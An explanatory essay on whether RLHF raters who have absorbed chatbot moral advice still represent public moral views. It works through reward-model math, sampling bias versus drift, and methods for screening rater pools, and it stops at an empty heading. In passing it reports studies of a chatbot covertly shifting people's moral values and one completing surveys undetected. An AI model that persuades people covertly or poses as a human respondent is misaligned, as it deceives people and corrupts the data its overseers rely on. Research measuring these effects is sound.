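# Do raters who have absorbed AI moral advice still represent the population's moral views?

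## What a moral rating is a sample of

Companies that build AI chatbots pay people to judge the chatbots' answers, then use those judgments to train and test later models. A *rater* is anyone a company pays or asks to do this work, and a *rater pool* is all the raters who produced one set of judgments. Some of the questions raters answer are factual, but many are moral, such as whether an answer is harmful or whether somebody in a story treated a relative badly. Developers often treat the moral ratings as a sample of what people in general think.

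*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) observes that people now take their own moral questions to chatbots. A rater may therefore come to work with a view that an earlier model helped to form, and that view then goes into the training of the next model. Whether this spoils the sample depends on what the ratings were a sample of.

### How ratings reach a model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions. Raters see a prompt with two or more candidate answers and choose one or rank them. The developers use these choices to train a second model, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The language model then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty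 that keeps the language model close to where it started. A variant called Direct Preference Optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists this kind of preference training as one of three methods developers use after a model's first training on raw text. The others are imitation of good example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. No program can check whether a reproach was fair, so developers rely largely on preference training for moral questions. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how some developers have an AI model rank answers using written principles. This requires fewer human judgments, but someone still has to choose the principles.

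The reward model usually rests on a simple formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer A. The best-fitting scores then differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. If 80 prefer A, the gap is about 1.4. The reward therefore depends on the share of raters on each side, whatever causes that share to change. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) trace how a small shift in the share affects each stage of training. A shift from 50% to 53% changes the score gap on one comparison by only about 0.12. But if the same shift recurs across a whole class of prompts, one style of answer gains a steady advantage, which the last stage of training can enlarge. Their paper is about raters under stress and offers a hypothesis with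 illustrative numbers, not a measurement, but the same algebra applies to a shift caused by AI advice.

Ratings also serve as a standard of comparison. Russo and colleagues gathered 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 verdicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For each dilemma, they compared the share of commenters who found the act acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that called it acceptable. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several prompts where the ideal behavior is disputable. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and adopted some changes where the two disagreed. It said the changes brought the document closer to public preferences. If the sample had misrepresented those preferences, the error could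 have carried over into the Model Spec.

### One dilemma, two kinds of label

One case in Russo and colleagues' collection involves a 16-year-old cashier whose supervisor is her 20-year-old sister. The cashier does well on her first shift but does not know the store's rule about keeping receipts for senior-discount drinks. The supervisor files a disciplinary write-up, although store protocol calls for a spoken warning first. At home, their parents side with the cashier, and the supervisor complains that her sister should have kept the family out of a work issue.

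Suppose 100 raters are asked whether the protocol calls for a spoken warning before a write-up and whether it was acceptable for the supervisor to file a write-up, and they split 60 to 40 on each question. On the protocol question, one group has misread the story, and anyone with the store's handbook can find out which. The split itself doesn't show what the rule is because, as *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out, the share of judges who give an answer is not the probability that the answer is correct.

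No handbook answers the question about acceptability. Some raters may have missed a detail, and a second reading will fix that. But two careful readers can agree on every event and still disagree about acceptability, because one cares most about treating all staff alike and the other thinks one sister owes the other a word in private. Once the misreadings are corrected, the 60% can often be checked only against the share of people who really hold that view. There may well be a right answer about the two sisters, but people have no agreed way to look it up.

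Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express the contrast in the notation of measurement theory. A claim such as "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" has one true label, μ, and every departure from it is error, whether the cause is a hard item, a careless rater or fatigue. When the question is whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, each rater *i* has their own true label, μ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is that person's stable way of seeing the matter, and ordinary error is added to that. They expect most tasks to mix the two, and the cashier's case does. A rater who overlooks the protocol has made an error, but one who thinks family comes first has a different δ, and correcting it would remove a moral view that the survey was meant to measure.

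According to Coyne, if ratings are evidence about a fact, the developer should pick raters who know the subject, can treat agreement among them as a good sign, and may reasonably keep only the majority verdict. If ratings are evidence about what a community believes, the raters should resemble the community, and the developer should keep the percentages because they show the spread of opinion. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard settles the matter, Coyne doubts that ratings are evidence of anything. The raters then act more like a small legislature, whose authority comes from representing everyone else, so the choice of raters matters even more.

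Some ratings are not samples of a view the rater already held. People asked about unfamiliar matters often answer to be cooperative, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever comes to mind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for signs of this in two rating datasets. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Raters without a settled view are presumably also the most easily swayed by a chatbot's framing, though the experiment did not test this.

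### Two reasons to want independent raters

On factual questions, the case for independence goes back to Condorcet in 1785. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (2021) gives his theorem in its usual form: if voters choose between two options independently, and each has the same probability above one half of being right, then adding voters makes the majority more likely to be right, with a probability that approaches 1. If each rater is right 60% of the time, the majority of three raters is right about 65% of the time and the majority of 101 about 98%, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out.

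If all 101 raters copy the same chatbot's answer, their errors no longer cancel out. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time, each rater's accuracy rises from 60% to 90%, but the group's accuracy falls from 98% to 90% because every rater now gives the same answer. Panels of AI judges have a milder form of this problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models with correlated errors were worth about two independent ones.

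Moral questions without an agreed answer need independent raters for another reason. The ratings estimate the share of the population that holds a view, not a correct verdict that emerges as errors cancel. If 60% of adults condemn the write-up, the share among 100 randomly chosen adults who answer independently will usually fall within ten percentage points of that figure, and the share among 1,000 within about three. Independence keeps the sample representative and lets each extra rater add information.

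For raters' moral views to count as independent, anything that shaped them must have shaped the views of the people they represent to the same degree. The raters need not be free of influence, since everyone's moral views come from somewhere, whether parents, a church or television. A rater who believes what her grandmother taught her is still a good draw from a population whose members also learned from their grandmothers.

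The effect of a shared adviser depends on whether raters are meant to represent the public or to judge a question of fact. If half the raters and half the public have taken a chatbot's advice on family quarrels, with the same effect on both, the raters still represent the public. They would be less reliable as a group on a question of fact, though, because their errors are now correlated. If half the raters but only a tenth of the public have taken the advice, the raters also misrepresent the public, by an amount that depends on the difference in exposure and on how far the advice moves people's views. Hiring more raters from the same pool will not fix this, because individual deviations with no common direction average out in a large dataset but a systematic shift remains, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show. Agreement among raters is not much reassurance either, since a common adviser could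 raise agreement while making the sample less representative.

### Whose views, and when

The *target population* is the people whose moral views the ratings should describe at a stated date, for example adults living in the United States on December 1, 2026. Developers do not always have one in mind. Coyne quotes OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They chose raters partly by how often the raters agreed with them, with a soft cut-off at 75%. Such a pool represents its employers, so it need not resemble the public. It is harder to say whom other pools represent. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) compares a dataset in which crowdworkers play the part of users, one in which actual users vote on answers, and one with raters from five countries. In *Data Annotation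 as Measurement* (2026), every participant said that choosing among experts, crowdworkers and AI systems was by far the biggest decision in managing raters.

The *estimand* is the quantity that a sample should estimate, such as the share of American adults who find the supervisor's write-up unacceptable. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) separate three kinds of pluralism that a model might aim for and insist that any claim of pluralism must also state whose preferences define success. A national average and the average for one age group are different estimands, even when both are estimated from the same survey.

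Researchers draw the pool from the population through a *sampling frame*, the list or channel they use to reach people. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) gives the example of a study of Dutch adolescents that recruits through high schools and so cannot reach those who do not attend one. A crowdwork platform is the same kind of frame. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) sampled more carefully than most in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people for them, nationally representative of five countries by age, gender, education and region. OpenAI's 1,000 participants had to read English, which the company listed as a source of selection bias.

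*AI exposure* means having received moral advice or moral framing from an AI system before rating, as when a rater asked a chatbot last month whether to report a relative at work. *Task-time AI use* means letting an AI system write or choose the answer during the task, as when a rater pastes the cashier's story into a chatbot and submits its verdict. After AI exposure, the answer is still the rater's own, wherever it came from, whereas task-time use may produce an answer that reflects no human view at all. Task-time use is easier to study because experimenters can introduce it themselves. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) showed AI suggestions to crowdworkers who were labeling quotations on subjective questions, and the suggestions anchored their labels. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that even in an objective task, raters who liked AI less corrected more of its wrong labels. A company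 can forbid task-time use, but it can hardly forbid exposure that happened before the task.

*Sampling bias* is a systematic gap between the rater pool's views and the target population's views at the same date, as when 60% of raters condemn the write-up today but only 50% of adults do. *Population drift* is a change over time in the target population itself, as when 50% of adults condemned it in 2024 and 60% do now. A developer who has only the ratings would see 60% instead of the expected 50% in either case. The standard correction for sampling bias in survey statistics is to give more weight to the kinds of people who are underrepresented in the pool. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) adapts this method to rater pools and reports better-calibrated models of offensive language. The method requires figures for both the pool and the population, so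 correcting for AI exposure requires a survey that asks the public about it.

### Four positions

People who accept these distinctions can still disagree about what to do with a pool of exposed raters. Some think these raters are a distorted sample, because chatbots have shaped their views more than the public's. Others think they represent a society that has changed, so a pool without AI influence would represent a public that no longer exists. Others hold that ratings should capture *considered judgment*, the view a person holds after information and reflection under good conditions, which a chatbot's advice may help or harm. And some hold that *minority positions*, the moral judgments or reasons that only a small share of the population holds, must stay in the data however small that share is.

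Whether exposed raters are distorted or representative is largely a factual question about how much AI advice they and the public have each absorbed. The argument for considered judgment changes the estimand from what people think to what they would think under better conditions, so even a perfect count of chatbot users would not settle it. The argument for minority positions calls for representation that even an unbiased sample can fail to provide. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) notes that majority voting discards the ratings of people with less popular opinions, which would happen even if no rater had ever used a chatbot. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with the criteria that OpenAI's participants wrote for good answers. It provides the full, conflicting set alongside a short one with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and warns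 that the short one often reflects the dominant perspectives in the pool.

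## How shared advice distorts a sample

A pool of raters exposed to AI moral advice can misrepresent the public this year and represent it well a few years later, even if no rater changes their mind.

### Drift and bias from the same advice

In the earlier example, a cashier told her parents about her sister's write-up. Suppose a minority of people think she owes her sister an apology for taking a work quarrel home. Let p₀ be the share who think so among people without AI exposure, and p₀ + d the share among people with it, where d is the effect of the advice. If chatbots tend to side with the cashier, d is negative. Let e_P be the exposed share of the target population and e_R the exposed share of the rater pool.

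The population's overall share is the average of its two groups, each counted by its size:

population = (1 − e_P) × p₀ + e_P × (p₀ + d) = p₀ + e_P × d

The pool's share follows in the same way:

pool = p₀ + e_R × d

Without AI advice the population would have stood at p₀, so the advice has moved it by e_P × d. That is the population drift, or at least the part of it that comes from AI. Sampling bias is the pool's share minus the population's share today:

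drift = e_P × d

bias = (e_R − e_P) × d

The two add up to e_R × d, the pool's whole distance from a public that had never asked a chatbot anything.

In an invented example, 20% of people without exposure and 10% of people with exposure think the cashier owes an apology, so d is −10 percentage points. Half the public and 90% of the raters have had AI advice. The share who think an apology is owed is therefore 15% among the public and 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 10% = 11% in the rater pool. Drift is −5 points and bias is −4. A developer who treats 11% as the public's figure misses more than a quarter of the people who hold this view.

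If the raters stay as they are and the public goes on adopting chatbots, the figures change as follows.

| Exposed share of the public | Public holding the view | Pool holding the view | Drift | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 11% | 0 | −9 |
| 50% | 15% | 11% | −5 | −4 |
| 90% | 11% | 11% | −9 | 0 |
| 100% | 10% | 11% | −10 | +1 |

The pool is at 11% in every row. Once 90% of the public has had AI advice, the pool is representative, because the public's exposure now matches the raters'. If the public's exposure then exceeds the raters', the bias changes sign and the pool has slightly too many dissenters. Because the ratings never change, separating bias from drift also requires data from outside the pool.

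Trends in the ratings also mislead. Suppose raters start using chatbots before the general public does. By the time half the public is exposed to AI advice, the raters' figure has fallen from 20% to 11%, while the public's has fallen only five points. Over the following years, the public's figure falls another four points and the raters' stays flat. A developer relying on the ratings would first overestimate the change in the public's moral views and then miss the rest of it.

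Training can enlarge a four-point bias in the rater pool. Suppose 15% of raters in an unbiased pool, but 11% in the biased one, prefer an answer telling the cashier to apologize over one telling her she did nothing wrong. Under the reward formula, the score gap between the two answers goes from about −1.73 to −2.09, a shift of 0.36 against the apology. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, in an ideally trained model a shift of Δr in the score gap multiplies the odds of one answer against the other by e^(Δr/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. With λ at 0.5, the odds of the apology answer fall by about half compared with a model trained on the unbiased pool. Real training will not match the ideal exactly, and a stronger penalty would reduce the effect.

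### When AI users were different to begin with

These formulas rest on the assumptions that exposed and unexposed people would have held the same views if chatbots did not exist, and that the advice has the same effect on everyone who takes it. Neither assumption is especially plausible.

Take the first. Let g be the gap that would separate AI users from everyone else even without AI, perhaps because users are younger. If p₀ is the share among non-users, the share among users is now p₀ + g + d. A survey comparing the two groups today can see only the sum g + d. The formulas become:

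drift = e_P × d

bias = (e_R − e_P) × (g + d)

Suppose the whole ten-point difference in the example existed beforehand, so that g is −10 and d is zero. Today's figures are still 15% for the public and 11% for the pool, a bias of −4. But the advice changed nobody's mind, so there has been no drift and the public was at 15% all along.

In this case, the bias also doesn't disappear as chatbots spread. When use grows from half the public to 90%, the new users keep their old views, so the public stays at 15%, the same raters stay at 11%, and the bias remains −4 points. Wider use can close the gap between raters and the public only to the extent that AI advice caused it.

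A prior difference between AI users and non-users can also hide an effect. Suppose users were initially more sympathetic to the supervisor, with 30% favoring an apology compared with 20% of non-users, and the advice lowered their share to 20%. Comparing the two groups would then show no difference, and the rater pool would match the public. But public support for an apology would still have fallen from 25% to 20%, the same five-point drift as in the original example.

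A developer can calculate the bias from current views and exposure alone, without knowing why users and non-users differ, as long as exposed raters resemble the exposed public and unexposed raters resemble the unexposed public. Measuring drift requires an estimate of what users would think if they had never had the advice, which data on current views can't provide.

Conversation between the two groups makes drift even harder to measure, because people who never use a chatbot have friends who do. If these conversations have already lowered the share among non-users from 22% to 20%, the true drift is −7 points, while the bias is still −4 points.

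The assumption that advice affects both groups equally matters even when exposure is equal. If the advice moves exposed raters by d_R and exposed members of the public by d_P, the bias is e_R × d_R − e_P × d_P, again setting prior differences aside. If 90% of both groups have had AI advice but it moves raters by −12 points and the public by −8, the pool stands at 9.2% and the public at 12.8%. Counting users can't establish whether people who read chatbot answers for a living rely on them more than other people do or have learned to distrust them, in which case the bias would run the other way.

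The effect will also differ from one question to the next. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's model of stress likewise allows for a shift that is large for some classes of prompt and near zero for others. We therefore can't infer the bias on eating meat, for example, from a bias of −4 on family quarrels.

### Why more raters do not help

Hiring more raters reduces random error but doesn't correct this bias, so it can make a developer more confident in the wrong number. In the worked example, the pool's true share is 11% and the public's is 15%. With 100 independent raters, the usual 95% confidence interval around 11% runs from about 5% to 17%, which includes the public's share. With 1,000 raters, it runs from about 9% to 13% and excludes it. With 10,000, the interval is just over one percentage point wide and still centered on 11%.

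The mixture model that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk built for stressed raters gives the reason in one line. If a fraction f of the ratings come from people in a stressed state, and stress shifts the chance of preferring an answer by δ, then the average over all ratings is

(1 − f) × p₀ + f × (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + f × δ

If stress from labeling disturbing text all day shifts 20% of ratings by 15 points, the average moves by 3 points whether there are a thousand ratings or a million. That whole shift is sampling bias, because the public does not do this work. AI advice also reaches the public, so it biases the sample only through the difference between its reach among raters and its reach among the public.

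The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out how much damage a small departure from random sampling can do. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts from a question that officials had put to statisticians: is a huge dataset that nobody sampled at random better than a small random survey? The answer comes from an identity for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

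Here N is the size of the population, n is the size of the sample, and σ is the spread of answers in the population. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation, across everyone in the population, between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. If people with a certain view are slightly less likely to be in the sample, ρ is slightly negative for that view.

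Random sampling keeps ρ to a typical size of about 1/√N, which cancels the effect of a large population. Without random sampling, nothing keeps ρ that small, and the square root multiplies it. Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. Survey data suggested a ρ of about −0.005 for people saying they would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, are no more accurate than answers from a simple random sample of about 400.

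In the rater example, an even weaker correlation of about −0.0002 is enough to produce the four-point error if 1,000 raters stand in for 255 million American adults. This pool is as accurate as a random sample of about 75 adults. A pool of a million raters with the same bias would be as accurate as a random sample of about 80.

Nobody can calculate the ρ in Meng's identity from the sample alone, because the sample has no data on the people it left out. Meng could estimate it because the election later revealed the true vote, but no comparable count exists for moral views on sisters and write-ups. The identity also assumes that each recorded answer is what the person really thinks. AI exposure doesn't violate this assumption, because the answer is still the rater's own, but using AI during the task may.

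### What happened to the vaccine surveys

Vaccination against COVID-19 gave statisticians a rare chance to check enormous surveys against an official count. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, compared three surveys of American adults with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. They found these errors in May 2021:

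| Survey | Typical number of responses | Overestimate of first-dose uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |

By one calculation, a week of Delphi–Facebook data in April 2021 was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. The smallest survey had the widest margins of error, and in 10 of its 11 rounds those margins included the official figure.

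Weighting did not correct the errors in the large surveys. The Census Bureau adjusted its results for education and race, but they were still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues also reweighted one round of the Axios–Ipsos data using only the age and gender adjustments available for Delphi–Facebook. The Axios–Ipsos overestimate rose from one point to two, while Delphi–Facebook was off by eleven points in the same period. Most of the difference between those surveys therefore came from whom they had reached. A developer who weights a rater pool by age and education should expect the same problem, unless AI exposure closely follows those two traits.

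The errors also grew, from a few percentage points in January to 17 by May, and Bradley and colleagues point out that this could have happened without any change in who answered. Early in the year, age and occupation largely decided who could get a vaccine. Later, vaccination depended more on personal choice, and if people who choose vaccination are also more likely to answer surveys, the same recruitment produces a larger bias. Likewise, a company can recruit raters the same way every year and the pool can still become unrepresentative, because something new has begun to separate its raters from everyone else.

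*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to an early version of the vaccine paper, argues that the data defect correlation leaves out survey errors other than sampling bias and does not help anyone judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. The point about the correlation is fair, and Bradley and colleagues accept in their published paper that in practice it also picks up errors from question wording. But their finding on trends does not depend on the correlation, because they compared the surveys directly with the official count and found that both large surveys overstated how fast vaccination was rising.

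Surveys in other countries had similar errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys in India. One had a median of 25,000 responses and was off by 37% on average, while the other had 2,700 responses and was off by 14%. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* reports a median error of 9.8 points across 34 surveys in Germany. Smaller surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues looked at three other small or medium-sized American surveys, and two of them missed the official figure.

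### How many independent raters a pool is worth

A shared adviser can also reduce a sample's precision by making the raters' answers correlated. The *effective sample size* is the number of independent raters that would give the same precision as the correlated ones.

The formula takes two steps. Suppose each of n raters' answers has variance σ², and any two answers have correlation r. The variance of the sum of all the answers is nσ² plus a term rσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

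variance of the average = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

With independent raters it would be σ²/n. The correlation has inflated it by the factor in the second bracket, which survey statisticians call the design effect, so

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 1,000 raters and a correlation r of only 0.01, the design effect is 10.99 and the effective sample size is about 91. With 10,000 raters, the effective sample size is about 99. As the number of raters grows, it approaches but never exceeds 1/r, which is 100 here. Clemen and Winkler studied such limits for dependent sources of information in general in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985).

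Close questions therefore become unanswerable in practice. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for comparing two AI models. If the true preference differs from an even split by a margin m, a study needs about 2.63/m² independent judgments to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. A thousand independent judgments can detect a 55–45 split, but ninety-one can detect only a split of about 67–33 or wider. Detecting a 60–40 split takes about 263, so no number of raters would be enough at a correlation of 0.01 across the whole pool.

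Nobody has measured the correlation among the raters used in RLHF, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge, so we don't know whether 0.01 is realistic. The closest well-studied case is the survey interviewer, who talks to many respondents and may nudge them all the same way. In *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects*, Olson, Smyth and colleagues (2020) report correlations between answers given to the same interviewer of 0.001 to 0.20 or more, with medians typically below 0.02. Moral questions may lie toward the upper end, because Stefkovics and Ligeti, who compared 31,270 such correlations from 28 countries in *What types of survey questions are prone to interviewer effects?*, found that attitude and other non-factual questions were especially susceptible.

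But an interviewer reaches only a few dozen people. If 20 interviewers each question 50 respondents, a correlation of 0.02 within each group means the 1,000 respondents provide as much information as about 505 independent ones. If a single adviser has influenced all 1,000, the same correlation reduces that number to about 48. Raters who use different chatbots would fall somewhere in between, depending on how much the chatbots' advice differs. The panel of nine AI judges that provided only as much information as two independent judges suggests that the advice may not differ very much.

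Raters who use AI during the task could distort a sample far more. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, asked each of seven AI models to judge the same items ten times. On a balanced set of reasoning questions, the correlations between repeated judgments ran from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten judgments from one model carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. If raters all pasted the cashier's story into the same chatbot, the correlation between their judgments would presumably be closer to that range than to 0.01.

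The lost precision and the bias are often the same shift seen at different times, so the lost precision is not always a second penalty. Before anyone knows which way chatbots lean on family quarrels, their influence is an uncertainty shared by all the raters, which the formula treats as correlation. Once the chatbots have given their advice, that influence is a fixed push in one direction. For a view that 15% of people hold, a common push of about four points either way corresponds to a correlation of about 0.0125. This limits the effective sample size to 1/0.0125, or 80, the same ceiling that Meng's approach gave for the biased pool. A developer who has already subtracted the expected bias should apply the formula only to the common influence that remains unpredictable.

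Whether the ceiling on effective sample size applies also depends on what is being estimated. If the advice has moved raters and the public equally, 1,000 randomly chosen raters give an effective sample of 1,000 for estimating what the public thinks today. The ceiling still applies to estimates of what the public would have thought without chatbots.

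## First position: exposed raters are a distorted sample

The first position holds that developers should ask what people would think about, say, family quarrels if no chatbot had ever advised them. Exposed raters' answers are poor evidence of that.

Moral ratings are useful because they are evidence about people that the model didn't produce. If an earlier model advised the raters, their answers partly reflect its advice. A developer that trains its next model on those answers is then partly measuring its own past output and treating it as public opinion. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, warn of a similar circularity when AI systems replace human respondents, because nobody can validate synthetic answers without outside data. According to the first position, this circularity can arise even when the respondents are human.

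In the cashier example, only 11% of the rater pool think she owes her sister an apology, compared with 20% of unexposed people. The other 89% of raters think she doesn't owe one, and nine points of that majority come from chatbots' influence. A developer who treats the 89% as evidence that its chatbot has been giving good advice is reasoning in a circle, because the advice helped produce that figure.

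This complaint would apply even if the pool matched today's public exactly. The raters' approval would still be weak evidence that the advice was sound, because they partly learned their standard from it. People sometimes accept advice because the reasons are good, but it's impossible to tell from the ratings alone when that has happened.

### How far a model can grade itself

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* measured this kind of circularity, though with suggestions on the screen instead of advice from weeks before. Crowdworkers labeled the themes in 200 quotations from conversations about COVID-19 in New York. The majority verdict included 40% of the labels proposed by OpenAI's GPT-4 when crowdworkers worked unaided, and 81–87% when other crowdworkers saw those proposals first. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, but its measured performance rose from 0.47 to 0.79, where 1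 is perfect. The number of quotations labeled with one theme, people basing their decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

Labels from a second model, Llama, matched GPT-4's labels better (0.62) than those of unaided people (0.44). Advice from one company's chatbot could therefore make another company's model appear to perform better. Advice that a rater took last month about a different quarrel presumably affects any single answer less than a suggestion shown beside the question, but it is much harder to remove.

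Absorbed advice would weaken statistical corrections too. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias in AI-written preference labels as any departure from human preferences, so it treats human labels as unbiased. Suppose an AI judge favors the apology 10% of the time, unexposed raters favor it 20% of the time, and exposed raters favor it 11% of the time. The judge is ten points off when compared with unexposed raters, but appears only one point off when compared with exposed raters.

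### Two different worries

Researchers who study crowd work and survey quality hold parts of this position, but most of them worry about AI use during the task. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers about text that crowdworkers write with AI, and advised restricting AI whenever a study measures attitudes or personal experience, which would cover most moral ratings. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth, showed in 2025 that a chatbot could complete online surveys undetected.

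Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, think the alarm is overstated. They distinguish between people who use AI to help with their answers, AI agents that complete a survey when a person gives them a link, and agents that operate inside a survey panel with no human involved. All three categories involve AI use during the survey itself, so their classification omits a person who types her own answer after a year of chatbot advice.

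Other researchers worry that people absorb views from AI. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that models favor common ways of writing and reasoning, that users adopt them, and that the resulting text becomes training data for later models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a similar loop. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) concludes that chatbots give developers "considerable power over our moral judgments." *Synthetic social data* (2025) warns both that respondents may use AI to answer and that a person who takes a chatbot for a neutral source may come to state different opinions.

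The full case for screening exposed raters must draw on both groups. Survey methodologists have tools for checking a participant pool, but they built most of them to detect problems other than exposure to AI moral advice.

### Keeping AI out of the task

The obvious remedy is to ask raters not to use AI and to make it harder to use. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, tested this when ChatGPT was less than a year old. They had 720 crowdworkers summarize medical abstracts under different combinations of requests and obstacles. A classifier estimated that AI wrote 27.6% of the summaries when there was no request or obstacle. The estimate fell to 15.9% when workers were directly asked not to use AI and saw the abstract as an image, so they couldn't copy the text. Asking people to write "in your own words"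 made no clear difference.

The human-written summaries that followed the direct request kept fewer of the essential keywords. Blocking copy and paste removes a useful clue, because pasting is one way to spot AI use. When asked afterwards, only 11 of the 31 workers who showed the most reliable signs of AI use admitted it.

Current practice is similar but stricter. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), in which raters judged posts about well-being, banned AI, blocked known browser agents and flagged anyone who selected and copied the text. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed researchers, 44 of whom had seen AI-written answers in their own data. Of these, 31 had taken precautions, most often a warning.

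These measures may be good enough for their purpose. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study that flagged under 1% of responses from 12 survey companies as probably not human, but about 16% of those from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The crowdwork company Prolific funded the study and built the detector, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't check it. Even a flawless detector, though, would pass every rater who has absorbed a chatbot's view and types it in her own words.

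In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot's effect on people's moral ratings was larger two weeks after the conversation than at the time, and participants didn't know it had been trying to persuade them. If one of them took a rating job on the fifteenth day, her ratings could still reflect that influence, even though she wasn't using a chatbot and didn't know she had any influence to report. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest using a laboratory or online supervision for studies that badly need unaided answers, but neither would detect her earlier exposure.

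### Scoring what a rater adds

In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) look for AI use in the pattern of a rater's answers, which makes their method a better candidate for finding absorbed advice. They build on peer prediction methods, which score raters without an answer key by how well their answers predict other raters' answers. Raters who copy the same chatbot would score well on ordinary peer prediction because their answers agree, so Zhang and colleagues count only the agreement that AI labels can't explain.

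For yes-or-no questions, the developer has an AI model answer the questions and groups them by its answer. Within one group, such as the acts that the AI calls acceptable, the developer picks a question and checks whether the rater and a random peer gave the same answer. A match adds a point. The developer then compares the rater's answer with a peer's answer to a *different* question from the same group, and a match subtracts a point. The rater's score is the average over many such draws.

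Suppose the AI calls a large number of acts acceptable. For half of them, 90% of careful raters agree, and for the other half only 30% do. Two careful raters then give the same answer 70% of the time when they judge the same act and 52% of the time when they judge different acts. A careful rater's score is the difference, 0.18. If a rater copies the AI, she answers "acceptable" every time. She matches a careful rater 60% of the time whether they judge the same act or different ones, so she scores zero.

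To test the method, Zhang and colleagues took existing ratings and replaced some raters with simulated cheats, who copied an AI model, guessed, or nearly always gave the most common label. In a dataset of preferences between AI answers, the method scored a real rater above a simulated cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 70% for the best alternative. On hateful comments, its advantage was only one percentage point.

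The method's guarantee for ordinary cheating covers raters who answer each question with either their own judgment or something uninformative, such as a guess or a copied answer. It doesn't cover raters who form a judgment and then blend it with the AI's. It would cover them only if the developer's AI labels accounted for nearly everything that AI answers have in common with one another and with human answers. In the tests, the labels didn't do this, even when all the AI answers came from the same model.

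Zhang and colleagues consider blending an unrealistic way to cheat. That seems right about cheats, since someone who wants to save effort won't think the question through first. But a rater who has absorbed AI advice blends without trying. Her sense of what sisters owe each other may come from her grandmother and her sense of a fair reprimand from a chatbot, and by the time she reads about the cashier, the two have merged into one opinion.

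Using these scores to screen moral raters has a worse problem. The model behind them assumes that each question has a true answer, which careful raters see imperfectly. Where no such answer exists, the score penalizes people for their views. Someone who has never used a chatbot but happens to agree with it on every question scores zero, the same as a copier. Someone who consistently disagrees with her peers can score below zero. A developer who dropped the low scorers would remove some copied answers, but would also lose honest raters who agree with the chatbot or hold rare views.

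### Recruiting people who don't use chatbots

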